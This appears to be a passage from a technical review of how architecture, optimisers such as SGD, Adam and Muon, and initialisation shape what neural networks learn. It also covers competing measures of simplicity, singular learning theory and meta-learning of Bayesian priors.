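Gradient descent also affects the order in which a network learns. Rahaman and colleagues, as summarised by Lai and Jin, found that networks fit the low frequencies of a function, its slow, smooth variations, before the high ones. This is called spectral bias. Kalimeris and colleagues found that a linear classifier can account for most of what a network has learned early in training, and that the network learns more complex functions later. Networks also seem to learn simpler statistics of the data before more complex ones. A network might first separate photographs of ships from those of frogs by their average colour, and only later use how neighbouring pixels vary together.

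A small two-layer network suggests a possible cause. It has to learn two independent parts of a task. For the stronger part, the product of weights a × b must reach 4, and for the weaker part, c × d must reach 1. All four weights start at 0.01, and the step size is 0.01. As in the earlier ReLU example, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight in its product, so small weights change slowly at first and then speed up. After 200 steps, the network has learned 99.5% of the stronger part but only 0.5% of the weaker one, which takes about 700 steps to pass 99%.

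If all four weights are zero, the gradient is also zero, although the loss is far from its minimum. Such a point is called a saddle. The network starts near one saddle, escapes it by learning the stronger part, and arrives near another, where c and d are still tiny. The loss therefore falls in stages, with plateaus in between. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) restates a known theorem that, in two-layer linear networks with small initial weights, the time to escape each saddle is proportional to 1/s, where s is the strength of the part the network learns next.

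If each part had one weight instead of two, both parts would approach their targets at the same relative speed. So gradient descent and the layers together produce the order in which the network learns the parts. Movement from saddle to saddle could explain why networks learn smooth variations and simple statistics first, if these are the strong parts of real tasks. For ordinary networks, this explanation is still an analogy, though some experiments support it.

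Learning the simple parts first can affect the finished network in two ways. Training may stop before the network learns the complicated parts, or the simple parts may already fit the training data, which leaves almost no gradient for learning anything else.

### Trained networks compared with random ones

If the architecture does most of the work, a trained network should resemble a random network that happens to fit the training data. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared two probabilities for each function f and training set S:

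- P_SGD(f|S), the share of training runs that end with f
- P_B(f|S), the probability that random weights compute f, given that they fit S.

The second is the Bayesian posterior when the prior is the distribution of functions under random weights.

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. They defined the network's function by its answers on 100 test images, so there were 2^100 possible functions, or about 1.3 × 10^30. They repeated the training up to a million times from different initial weights, stopping each run once the network classified every training image correctly. They also drew a million samples from an estimate of the posterior.

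The two distributions were very similar. In both, the same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability, and a given function's two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. The agreement also held for Adam and other variants of SGD, and for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing. The match was looser for an LSTM that classified film reviews. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main reason networks generalise, and that the choice of optimiser has a smaller effect.

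The match is less surprising than it may seem, because errors on different images were almost independent. The probability of a whole function therefore follows approximately from 100 numbers, the chances of getting each image wrong. The agreement then largely means that both methods tend to get the same few images wrong. The posterior was also an estimate based on Gaussian processes, which describe random networks exactly only when the layers are infinitely wide.

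Some work on SGD uses "Bayesian" in another sense. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) considers SGD with a constant step size, which approaches a minimum and then keeps bouncing around it. With suitable settings, the weights it visits there approximate samples from the posterior near that minimum. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample from the posterior more broadly if the noise from its random batches were equally strong in all directions and constant throughout training. Real gradient noise generally does not meet this condition.

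### Search without gradients

A more direct test is to find weights without gradients. In "guess and check", researchers draw random weights until a network fits the training set, then test it on new examples. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) shows why this can work. If random weights compute the right function with probability p, the number of training examples needed grows only with log(1/p). But the number of guesses can grow as fast as 1/p, which limits experiments to tiny training sets.

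Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues used this method to argue for the volume hypothesis, the idea that networks that generalise well take up most of the space of weights that fit the data. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7 and 2,000 networks for each method. With the original initialisation, which drew weights evenly between −1 and 1, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on new images and random guessing reached 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%, while random guessing stayed about the same.

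The original weights were too large for SGD. They produced such large outputs that the loss was almost zero as soon as the network got the training images right, so the gradients became tiny and the weights hardly moved. The scale of the weights makes no difference to guessing, because in a ReLU network it affects only the size of the outputs, not the answers. Peleg and Hein also found that greater depth harmed both methods, while wider layers helped SGD and had little effect on guessing. They attribute the effect of width to SGD's bias toward larger margins.

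Other researchers disagree about depth. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that, in a simplified model, guessing gets worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, also found that depth helped on a small task with points arranged in spirals. On that task, typical networks that fit the training data were very accurate on new points.

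*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* suggests that the amount of data explains some of the conflicting results. Its experiments used networks whose weights could only be −1 or 1. They estimated how many weight settings reached each test accuracy, using a random walk designed to avoid accuracies it had already visited often. This allowed experiments with up to 600 training images, although some estimates took more than three weeks. For the basic network on handwritten digits, the test accuracies were as follows:

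| Training images | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent on all images at once | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

As the number of images rises from 30 to 600, gradient descent's advantage in accuracy over the typical random network falls from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5, and SGD's falls from 27.4 to 6.7. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* takes this to mean that the optimiser dominates when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data increase. But rising accuracy also leaves less room for a gap. The typical random network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. For SGD, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. So SGD's advantage shrinks by both measures, but gradient descent's shrinks only in percentage points.

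The randomness in SGD does not seem to be essential either. According to Lai and Jin, Geiping and colleagues trained a network on all of its images at once, added explicit regularisation, and reached 95.67% on CIFAR-10, about as accurate as a well-tuned SGD run. These experiments show that networks can generalise without SGD, or without any gradients, but gradient descent can add a lot of accuracy, especially on small datasets.

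### SGD, Adam and Muon

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should choose an optimiser partly for the kind of solution it produces, as they already do with architectures. Choosing one this way would specify a bias in the loosest sense.

Muon, a recent optimiser that DeepSeek used for its V4 model, shows how large the difference can be. It splits a layer's gradient matrix G into independent directions with different strengths, G = U S Vᵀ, where S contains the strengths. It then sets all the strengths to 1 and moves the weights along U Vᵀ. In the example with parts of strength 4 and 1, a simplified version of Muon increases the weights for both parts at the same speed. The weights need to reach 2 for the stronger part and 1 for the weaker part, so the network finishes the weaker part first, in half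 the time. Training has no long plateaus and no longer goes from simple to complex.

Dragutinović and colleagues tested what this does to generalisation. In one task, they trained small transformers to count in a circle from 1 to 8 in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested them on steps of −2, as in 1, 7, 5, 3, 1. The network trained with SGD did nearly as well on this new step as on the step of 2, while the one trained with Muon did badly. In another task, they trained linear networks on only 14 of the 49 combinations of seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output. Both SGD and simplified Muon fitted the training data perfectly, but the network trained with SGD learned the rule that all combinations shared, while the one trained with simplified Muon memorised the combinations it had seen.

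SGD's preference can also be a disadvantage. In a third experiment, each training image contained a handwritten digit and one bright pixel whose position also indicated the label. After training, the researchers moved the pixel to the position for a different digit. The SGD network mostly relied on the digit, while the Muon network mostly relied on the pixel. But when the researchers made the pixel brighter, it became the stronger feature, and Muon learned the digits better than SGD did.

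These are toy tasks, and Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to train large models with plain SGD. One difficulty, described in *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), is that SGD makes little progress on rare words in language modelling, while Adam does much better. So the designer of a large language model cannot simply switch to SGD to get its bias toward simple solutions.

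Networks with equal test accuracy can still differ in other ways. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that learned modular arithmetic, some trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and others found by a sampling method that favours the kinds of solution that take up the most parameter space. When the networks then had to memorise noisy new data, the sampled ones kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW ones dropped to about 75%. The volume hypothesis may describe test accuracy quite well but not other properties that depend on the optimiser.

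### How quickly training forgets its starting weights

In the linear example, starting at (1, 0) instead of (0, 0) changed the solution permanently. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this dependence remains in practical networks in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* They trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 and varied only the scale of its initial weights, from 0.1 to 2.5, with ten random seeds for each setting. The table gives the gap in average test accuracy between the best and worst scales, for batches of 128 images.

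| Training method | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| SGD, step size 0.001 | 26.5 |
| The same for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 | about 26 |
| SGD, step size 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, step size 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, step size 0.01, strong L2 penalty | 0.3 |
| Adam, step size 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Muon, step size 0.001 | 4.0 |
| Standard tuned SGD with momentum, weight decay and altered images | 0.0 |

With SGD at the smallest step size, every network got at least 99.5% of the training images right, but accuracy on new images ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%. The standard method removed the gap and gave the highest accuracy, 94.2%.

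Das and colleagues explain these results with a simple network whose output is a × b × x. If the steps are extremely small, gradient descent never changes a² − b². For example, if it starts from (a, b) = (2, 0) with a target product of 3.75, it ends at (2.5, 1.5), where a² − b² is still 4. An L2 penalty of strength λ shrinks this difference in proportion to e^(−2λt), so the starting point gradually has less effect. Larger steps and noise from small batches also reduce the difference, but more slowly.

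For real networks, they propose measuring training time differently for each method. With step size η, batch size b and K steps, forgetting depends on

- Kη²/b for plain SGD
- Kηλ for SGD with an L2 penalty
- Kη for Adam and similar methods.

For SGD at the smallest step size, the first quantity is about 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000, which explains why longer training made no difference. For Adam, the corresponding quantity is about 93 after 300 epochs. With the L2 penalty, a value of 0.94 left a gap of 17.4 points, and a value of 4.7 reduced the gap to less than one point. Das and colleagues present these formulas as a way to organise their results, because they have proved them only for linear networks.

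They conclude that the Occam's razor that matters in practice comes from regularisation that accumulates during training, explicit or not, rather than from the functions that random networks tend to compute. This goes further than their experiment supports. Their networks use ReLU and batch normalisation, a close relative of layer normalisation. Judging by Teney and colleagues' results, the scale of the initial weights should then have little effect on which functions random networks compute. But it greatly affects how fast they learn. In a normalised layer, making the weights 25 times larger makes the gradient 25 times smaller, so one step of SGD changes the weights about 625 times less relative to their size. The gaps in the table may therefore reflect slow learning more than a lasting bias towards certain functions. Even when training removes the effect of the initial scale, the architecture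 stays the same, and any bias it creates can continue to act throughout training.

### Do different runs learn the same thing?

Training is path-dependent if runs that differ only in their random seed or the order of their data end with different functions. A linear model trained to zero squared error reaches the same solution from a given starting point, whatever the order of its examples. Deep networks may reach different solutions because, as Pascanu and colleagues note, their loss can have many minima, and an optimiser that uses only local information may not always reach the same one.

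Of the million runs by Mingard and colleagues, 90% ended in one of a few tens of functions, which suggests little path dependence. But the networks were so accurate that their answers could not differ much. With two possible labels, two networks give different answers only where exactly one of them is wrong. The average error was 1.88%, so two runs can differ on fewer than four of the 100 images on average.

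Seeds had a much larger effect in Manir and Rupa's grokking experiments, where one of five otherwise identical networks didn't learn the general rule in the time allowed. Das and colleagues cite evidence that seeds also affect language models, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Their own experiment doesn't settle the question, because it compares average accuracies at different weight scales, and ten networks could have the same accuracy but make different mistakes.

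A better test would compare runs on inputs where the training data allow more than one answer, such as the unseen step of −2 or the images with a misplaced pixel. Two optimisers that fit the same training data gave different answers on these inputs. If runs with different seeds also gave different answers, a designer who had fixed the architecture, the data and the optimiser would still not know how the next run would generalise.

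## Is what a network finds simple what people mean by simple?

Researchers who report that networks prefer simple functions measure simplicity in different ways. Some use the length or running time of a program. Others use the size of the weights, the number of parameters that matter, how much of the function consists of low frequencies, or how many inputs can each change the output on their own. These measures often agree, but some functions are simple by one measure and complex by another.

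### Three functions of twenty digits

Three functions each take a string of 20 binary digits and return 0 or 1. The first returns the string's first digit. The second, parity, returns 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. The third returns 1 for a thousand randomly chosen strings and 0 for the other million or so.

| Function | Program length | Running time | Average sensitivity | Sum of squared weights in a hand-built network |
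|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first digit | One line | 1 step | 1 | 2 |
| Parity | One line | 20 steps | 20 | 477 |
| Random list | About 11,500 bits | About 20 steps | 0.04 | 21,000 |

Parity is far simpler than the random list by program length but far more complex by sensitivity. Its program is very short, but its sensitivity is the highest possible because changing any digit changes the answer. The list needs a long program because almost any way of writing it down has to identify all thousand strings, but its sensitivity is close to zero because the output is 0 almost everywhere.

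Ranking functions like these by frequency gives the same order as ranking them by sensitivity. Any function of binary digits is a sum of parities over different groups of digits, much as a sound is a sum of waves, and a parity's frequency is the number of digits in its group. A function's average frequency, with each parity weighted by its squared strength, equals its average sensitivity.

The last column depends on how the network represents the function. A ReLU network can compute parity from s, the number of 1s, as

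s − 2 × ReLU(s − 1) + 2 × ReLU(s − 2) − ... − 2 × ReLU(s − 19),

which alternates between 0 and 1 as s increases. This takes 20 hidden units, each with 20 input weights of 1. For strings of 40 digits, the sum of squared weights rises from 477 to 1,757, while the program stays the same. The program states the rule for one digit and repeats it, but this network needs separate weights for every digit. Weight size happens to rank these three functions in the same order as program length, but it did not do so for the ReLU slopes or the LSTM that counts letters.

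Most people would probably call parity simple and the random list complicated, and program length ranks them the same way. Abudy and colleagues cite experiments in which people generalise roughly as MDL predicts, for instance when learning new words from very few examples. But few people can see at a glance whether 20 digits contain an odd number of 1s, though they can easily see what the first digit is. "Simple" can mean easy to state or easy to see, and the transformers that favoured low sensitivity had a bias closer to the second meaning.

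### The learning coefficient

Counting weights is a poor measure of complexity, because some weights hardly affect the output and others can compensate for each other. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces the count with a quantity called the learning coefficient, written λ. It starts from weights w* that fit the data as well as possible and asks how much of the surrounding weight space fits nearly as well. Let V(ε) be the volume of the nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks,

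V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number that has a smaller effect.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows what λ measures. If the excess loss is a² + b², the weights with excess loss below ε form a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the excess loss is a², b has no effect and the region is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. If it is a⁴, the loss is flatter near the minimum and the strip has width 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the three regions by factors of 10,000, 100 and 10.

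In a regular model, every parameter matters separately, so each of the d parameters adds 1/2 to λ, giving λ = d/2. Neural networks are singular, meaning they have degenerate directions, such as b in a model with parameters a and b whose excess loss is a². Their λ can therefore be much smaller than d/2.

Watanabe's free-energy formula shows how this affects Bayesian learning:

F_n = n × L_n(w*) + λ × log n + smaller terms.

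Here n is the number of training examples, and L_n(w*) is the average loss on them at the best weights, measured as a negative log-likelihood. The logarithm is natural. F_n is the free energy of a region of weight space. The region's posterior probability is proportional to e^(−F_n), so regions with lower free energy are more probable.

The term λ × log n comes from the volume of weights that still fit well after n examples. An excess loss of ε per example multiplies the likelihood of n examples by e^(−nε), so only weights with an excess loss below about 1/n still fit well. Their volume is about (1/n)^λ, whose negative logarithm is λ × log n. Even with a uniform prior over the weights, a degenerate region is favoured because more of its weights still fit after n examples.

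Suppose one region fits perfectly and has λ = 10, while another has λ = 2 but an additional loss of 0.01 per example. With 1,000 examples, their free energies are about 69 and 24, so the posterior overwhelmingly favours the second region, although it is slightly wrong. The posterior switches to the first region at about 7,100 examples. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, discuss such switches for a learner that is looking for a program. They also warn that the smaller terms in the formula may matter a good deal there, so λ is only a starting point.

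The learning coefficient, λ, is also a kind of description length. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) proved that a two-part code exists whose length exceeds the best possible code's by λ × log n, apart from smaller terms. As in Hinton and van Camp's method, weights that need little precision take few bits, so functions that fill more of the weight space get shorter descriptions, and the architecture therefore provides the description language.

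They compared this measure with practical compression in Pythia, a family of language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each model's weights to evenly spaced values and found how few values they could use before the loss rose by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ were harder to compress, and the relation was almost exactly linear over a large part of training. This agreement is encouraging, but the estimated λ and the number of values needed both rose during training, so some of the correlation may only reflect how long each model had trained. Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, and the estimates are sensitive to the method's settings.

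### Simple does not always mean short

Murfet and Troiani show that a low learning coefficient (λ) can reflect something other than a short program. They consider a universal machine that reads a program's code from a tape and has a small probability of misreading each symbol. These probabilities turn the separate programs into points in a continuous space, so λ can be defined for each one. λ depends on how fast the output deteriorates as misreadings become more common.

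Suppose the machine misreads one symbol with probability ε, and a single misreading spoils the output. The loss then grows like the square of the error probability, ε², so λ = 1/2. Now suppose a second program has the machine read the same symbol three times and follow the majority. The output is wrong only if at least two readings fail, which happens with probability of about 3ε², so the loss grows like ε⁴ and λ = 1/4. If the voting itself is error-free, then after a million examples the region around the second program is about 32 times as probable as the region around the first, even though the second program is longer.

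Murfet and Troiani prove a general bound. If there are d possible kinds of error and the program still gives the right output after any C of them, then

λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1)).

With 30 kinds of error, the bound is 15 for a program that corrects none and 7.5 for one that corrects any single error. The bound covers only the errors the model allows, and some errors, such as one in the last step, come too late for any program to correct. Error correction can also raise λ, so the posterior does not favour every form of redundancy. If the program stores three copies of the symbol and reads each copy once, the same kind of calculation gives λ = 3/4, which is higher than for the unprotected symbol because most of the copies have to be right.

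Many of a program's symbols may matter less than its length suggests. Murfet and Troiani examined a small program that checks whether a string contains the letter A. Of 30 independent directions in which the code could go wrong, only four raised the loss up to second order. They tested the program only on strings of one or two letters and ran it for only two steps, so this is an illustration, not a typical figure.

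Two programs of equal length that compute the same function can therefore have different posterior probabilities. This partly supports Furman's view that a learner, at least a Bayesian one, can distinguish programs and not just functions. It is unknown whether gradient descent also favours error correction. One possible sign that it does is the backup heads in transformers, which are parts of the attention mechanism that take over when researchers disable another part.

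### Shortcuts

A network can also learn the wrong feature because it is simpler. Suppose a network is trained to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which most of the waterbirds are on water. Checking the background is easier than recognising bills and feet, so the network may rely on the background and misclassify a duck photographed in a meadow. Chang, Wang and Sun recount in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) that Harshay Shah and colleagues used synthetic datasets in 2020 to show that an excessive simplicity bias can make networks generalise badly to new kinds of data and make them easier to fool.

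*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-part MDL score to the choice between such features. Suppose the background takes 100 bits to learn to use and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty per label, while the bird's shape takes 2,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The background has the lower total up to 4,750 examples, after which the shape does. A more complicated model that also recognises each photographer's habits might take 10,000 bits and leave 0.05. It has the lowest total after 160,000 examples, although it may fail with a new photographer.

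More data can therefore first move a learner from a shortcut to a reliable feature, and later from the reliable feature to a complicated one that works only in conditions like those in training. At dataset sizes between these two switches, the preference for simplicity helps keep the network on the reliable feature. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the data can then act as regularisation.

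They tested this with handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The colour of a digit was a simple but unreliable clue. In other runs, a pattern of pixels at the edge of the image was a more reliable clue than the digit's shape, but the network had to memorise many such patterns to use this clue. To find out what a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and measured the drop in accuracy.

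As predicted, networks stopped using colour sooner when it was a less reliable clue, and they took longer to start using edge patterns when there were more of them to memorise. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts sudden switches, but the networks switched gradually. Marty and colleagues expect real tasks to be messier, because their theory assumes each candidate model uses a separate set of features.

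The high correlation is weaker evidence about human notions of simplicity than it may seem. To estimate the bits for a model, Marty and colleagues trained networks on growing datasets in which only one feature was informative. They then added up how much worse each network predicted the next examples than it did after full training. By this measure, a feature is simple if this kind of network needs few examples to learn it. The experiment shows that when several features are present, networks tend to use the one they learn most easily on its own. A person looking at the images might judge the features' simplicity differently.

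Marty and colleagues also point out that pretraining can change how many bits a network needs to use each feature. A network that has already learned to recognise shapes from other images needs fewer additional bits to use them, so it may stop relying on the background sooner.

### When a stronger bias helps

Chang and colleagues strengthened and weakened the simplicity bias of CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. They replaced ReLU with a smoother activation in versions built on a convolutional network, and rescaled the layer normalisation in a vision transformer. They then trained the models further on particular tasks.

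Chang and colleagues first needed to check that the bias had changed. An existing method measures how much a model's output varies as one image gradually turns into another. For one convolutional model, this value was about 0.31 at every level of smoothing of the activation function. They instead blended the coarse and fine details of the images separately, then divided the model's sensitivity to coarse details by its sensitivity to fine ones. This ratio rose steadily from 1.59 to 2.42 as the activation became smoother. Measures of sensitivity and frequency, which agree exactly for functions of binary digits, can therefore differ for image models.

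| Task (same convolutional model) | Original activation | Smoother activation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and two newer versions of its test set | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Photographs from wildlife cameras | 34.9% | 36.6% |
| Deliberately altered images (PGD attack) | 41.2% | 26.6% |

The wildlife figures are F1 scores, which penalize both missed animals and false alarms, and the others are accuracies. Models did best on the wildlife task with less smoothing than on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the wildlife pictures are larger and contain more useful detail. The vision transformer already had a stronger simplicity bias than the convolutional models, and its wildlife score improved when Chang and colleagues weakened that bias.

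In the third task, an attacker used the network's gradients to find tiny pixel changes that made the network misclassify images. Robustness to most such attacks fell as the bias became stronger. The vision transformer's accuracy under the same attack fell from 32.5% with the weakest bias tested to 17.3% with the strongest. This may be because classifying the altered images correctly requires a more complicated boundary between the classes.

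These findings agree with Shah and colleagues on attacks but not on new kinds of data, where a stronger bias helped. The datasets may explain the difference, because Shah and colleagues built theirs to test the effects of simplicity bias, while CIFAR-10 and the wildlife photographs contain no deliberate shortcut. However, the gains are small, and smoothing the activation may change other things about the network besides its simplicity bias.

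### Is any notion of simplicity privileged?

Some critics object that none of these measures is the right one. Muhlstein argues in *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) that the choice of language can put any finite set of hypotheses in any order of simplicity, because any computable way of assigning codes to hypotheses is a valid language. In a language with a one-symbol command for the random list, the list would be simpler than parity. The invariance theorem does not rule this out for any finite amount of data.

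Muhlstein argues that judging a language with such a command to be unnatural also depends on a choice of language. Described in Python, the language with the special command is Python plus a long definition, but Python may be the one that needs a long definition when described in that language, so each counts as the simplest when it is the starting point. Murfet and Troiani accept a similar limit on their own measure, because a universal machine with built-in shortcuts would give the same program a different λ.

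*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) goes further and argues that complexity is a property of a statement's form, while generalisation depends on what the statement allows. If a language had a separate word for every possible fact, every rule would be one word long and all rules would be equally simple. Bennett proposes choosing the weakest rule that gives the right answers, the one that excludes the fewest possibilities. He reports that weak rules generalised 110% to 500% better than short ones in earlier experiments. But his proof that this choice is optimal assumes that all tasks are equally likely, and that assumption needs a defence, just as Wolpert's uniform average did.

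Both critics accept that simple theories tend to work in practice, and try to explain why. Muhlstein argues that no real learner starts from nothing. Evolution, culture and science have shaped people's sense of what is simple, and engineers pass some of it on when they choose an architecture and a training method. After so much shared learning, notions of simplicity become stable and start to look universal. Bennett argues that a finite vocabulary cannot have a short form for everything, so a process that favours versatility, such as natural selection, will give short forms to the rules that are useful most often. On his account, brevity and good generalisation go together because versatile rules have received short forms, not because brevity causes good generalisation.

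These explanations fit the evidence that different measures of simplicity often agree on natural data. Teney and colleagues' three measures agreed for random networks, and the learning coefficient tracked compressibility in language models trained on ordinary text. However, the agreement is an empirical regularity, and it fails for parity, for the LSTM that counts letters, and for one of the two measures that Chang and colleagues tried on images. A designer can estimate which of two features a network will find simpler by training the same kind of network on each feature separately, as Marty and colleagues did, but first has to know what the competing features are.

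## Can a chosen prior be taught through training data?

A designer can also try to teach a prior by example. The designer draws many tasks from the prior, trains a network on them, and hopes that the network's predictions on new tasks will reflect the same prior. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. Sampling from a prior is often easy even when calculating with it is not. For example, one can sample from the Solomonoff prior by feeding random bits to a universal computer and recording its output.

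*Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) describes two versions of meta-learning. In memory-based meta-learning, the weights stay fixed after training, and the network adapts to a new task using its memory of the current sequence. Here the designer shapes the learned prior. In model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), training finds starting weights from which gradient descent adapts the network to each new task. This changes the initialisation, which is part of the training bias.

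### Why training on samples leads to Bayesian predictions

Suppose a designer wants a network to give each coin a 90% prior probability of being fair and a 10% prior probability of having heads on both sides. For each of 8,000 training sequences, the designer picks a coin at random with these probabilities and tosses it 20 times. The network has to predict each toss from the earlier ones, with no label for the kind of coin.

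About 900 of the 7,200 sequences from fair coins begin with three heads, as do all 800 from two-headed coins. In about 1,250 of these 1,700 sequences, or 73.5%, the fourth toss is also heads. To minimise its average log loss, the network has to predict heads with this probability. Bayes' rule gives the same number. Three heads raise the probability of a two-headed coin from 10% to 47%, and 0.47 × 1 + 0.53 × 0.5 is 0.735. The network doesn't have to calculate a posterior, because the prior determines how often each kind of sequence appears in the training data.

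Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, review the general result. If designers sample tasks from a prior and train a network to predict the next symbol, the predictor with the lowest expected loss is

P(next | so far) = Σ P(task | so far) × P(next | task, so far), summed over all tasks.

Training data can teach a network to match Bayesian prediction under the designer's prior if the network can represent that predictor and training finds it. In practice, both conditions hold only approximately.

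The result also depends on which sequences are common in training. After 19 tails, the Bayesian prediction is 50%, because the coin must be fair. But only about one training sequence in 580,000 begins this way, so a wrong prediction there hardly affects the loss. Training does not constrain the prediction for a 21st toss, because every training sequence ends at the 20th. Genewein and colleagues also point out that no prompt can make even the ideal predictor converge on a task with a prior probability of zero, such as a coin with two tails.

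There is some evidence that large language models deviate from Bayesian prediction. When the order of the data does not matter, Bayesian predictors have the martingale property, which means that their predictions do not drift on average as they receive data sampled from those predictions. In tests cited by Genewein and colleagues, Falck and colleagues found that leading language models systematically violate this property. Genewein and colleagues attribute such violations to the gap between real networks and the ideal one.

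### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried to teach networks the Solomonoff prior. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each program for up to 1,000 steps, and trained each network on 64 million output sequences of up to 256 symbols. They proved that the distribution of such data approaches the Solomonoff prior as the limits on program length, running time and output rise. A network that learned this distribution perfectly would also approach the prior, but they call the assumptions behind this step unrealistic.

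One experiment tested whether networks can learn Bayesian prediction at all, using binary sequences in which the probability of the next digit depends on a varying number of earlier digits. These sequences were chosen because an algorithm can calculate the right answer for them. The largest transformer matched the exact Bayesian predictor, and the largest LSTM came close. On sequences four times as long as those in training, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best.

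Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for the random programs. Larger networks predicted the outputs better, and the outputs of longer programs were harder to predict. Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested the trained networks on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and found a small gain in accuracy for the transformers. They say they cannot guarantee that the networks are universal predictors in Solomonoff's sense.

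Most random programs do nothing interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues found that changing the sampling probabilities could make interesting ones 137 times as common. They proved that the resulting prior is still universal but belongs to a different universal machine. Adjusting the sampling therefore amounts to choosing a different programming language, and this can alter which explanations rank as simplest on small datasets.

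### Distilling a prior into starting weights

In *One model for the learning of language* (2022), Yang and Piantadosi presented a Bayesian learner that searches for simple programs that could have generated the strings it has seen. It can learn many formal languages from ten or fewer strings, but takes between one minute and seven days per language. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025), McCoy and Griffiths tried to give a network a similar prior.

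They defined languages using a few basic operations, such as joining strings, choosing between them, repeating them, and coordinating two parts of a string. For example, the language defined by an A, then one or more Cs, then an F or a B contains ACF, ACB, ACCF and so on. Languages that need fewer operations have a higher prior probability.

McCoy and Griffiths did not use Yang and Piantadosi's prior because it produced too many trivial languages. Of 10,000 languages they sampled from it, 94.4% contained only one string. A prior can therefore be good for choosing between hypotheses but a poor source of training data.

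They drew 25,000 languages from their own prior and used MAML to train an LSTM on them. For each language, they copied the network, trained the copy on up to 200 strings and measured its loss on 1,000 other strings. They then adjusted the original weights so that a copy trained in the same way would do better.

The earlier network with two weights shows how a starting point can hold a bias. Its output is w1 × x1 + w2 × x2, and training on the input (1, 1) changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference never changes. Suppose the correct weights differ by 3 in every sampled task, as in (4, 1) or (2.5, −0.5). MAML would then find a starting point such as (3, 0). From there, training on a single example that pairs (1, 1) with 5 moves the weights to (4, 1), so the network also gives the right answer for (1, 0).

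McCoy and Griffiths tested their LSTM on the 56 languages from Yang and Piantadosi's study, none of which it had seen. They measured success with an F-score based on whether the network's 25 most probable strings belong to the language and whether the network produces the language's 25 most probable strings. The network needed almost as few examples as the Bayesian learner and took at most five minutes per language. The same LSTM with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian learner.

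The effect on English was much smaller. After training on 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to their children, the network with the prior had a perplexity of 19.66, compared with 19.75 for a network that started from random weights. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. Across network sizes and amounts of text, the prior helped most in small networks with little text and in large networks with a lot of it. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in the preprint of the same paper, report the largest gain for a small network trained on one thirty-second of the data, where the prior lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. For their largest network, trained on half the data, it lowered perplexity from 23.4 to 22.7.

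To check whether the network had learned the intended bias, McCoy and Griffiths removed operations from the prior and repeated the meta-training. Without repetition, the network did much worse on languages that require repetition. Removing synchronisation, which keeps parts of a string in step, hurt performance only on languages that require synchronisation. The results for English were less clear. Removing synchronisation also made the network worse at handling long chains of phrases, which they had not expected. They concluded that the method reliably transfers a bias for tasks like those in meta-training, but that its effects on other tasks are less predictable.

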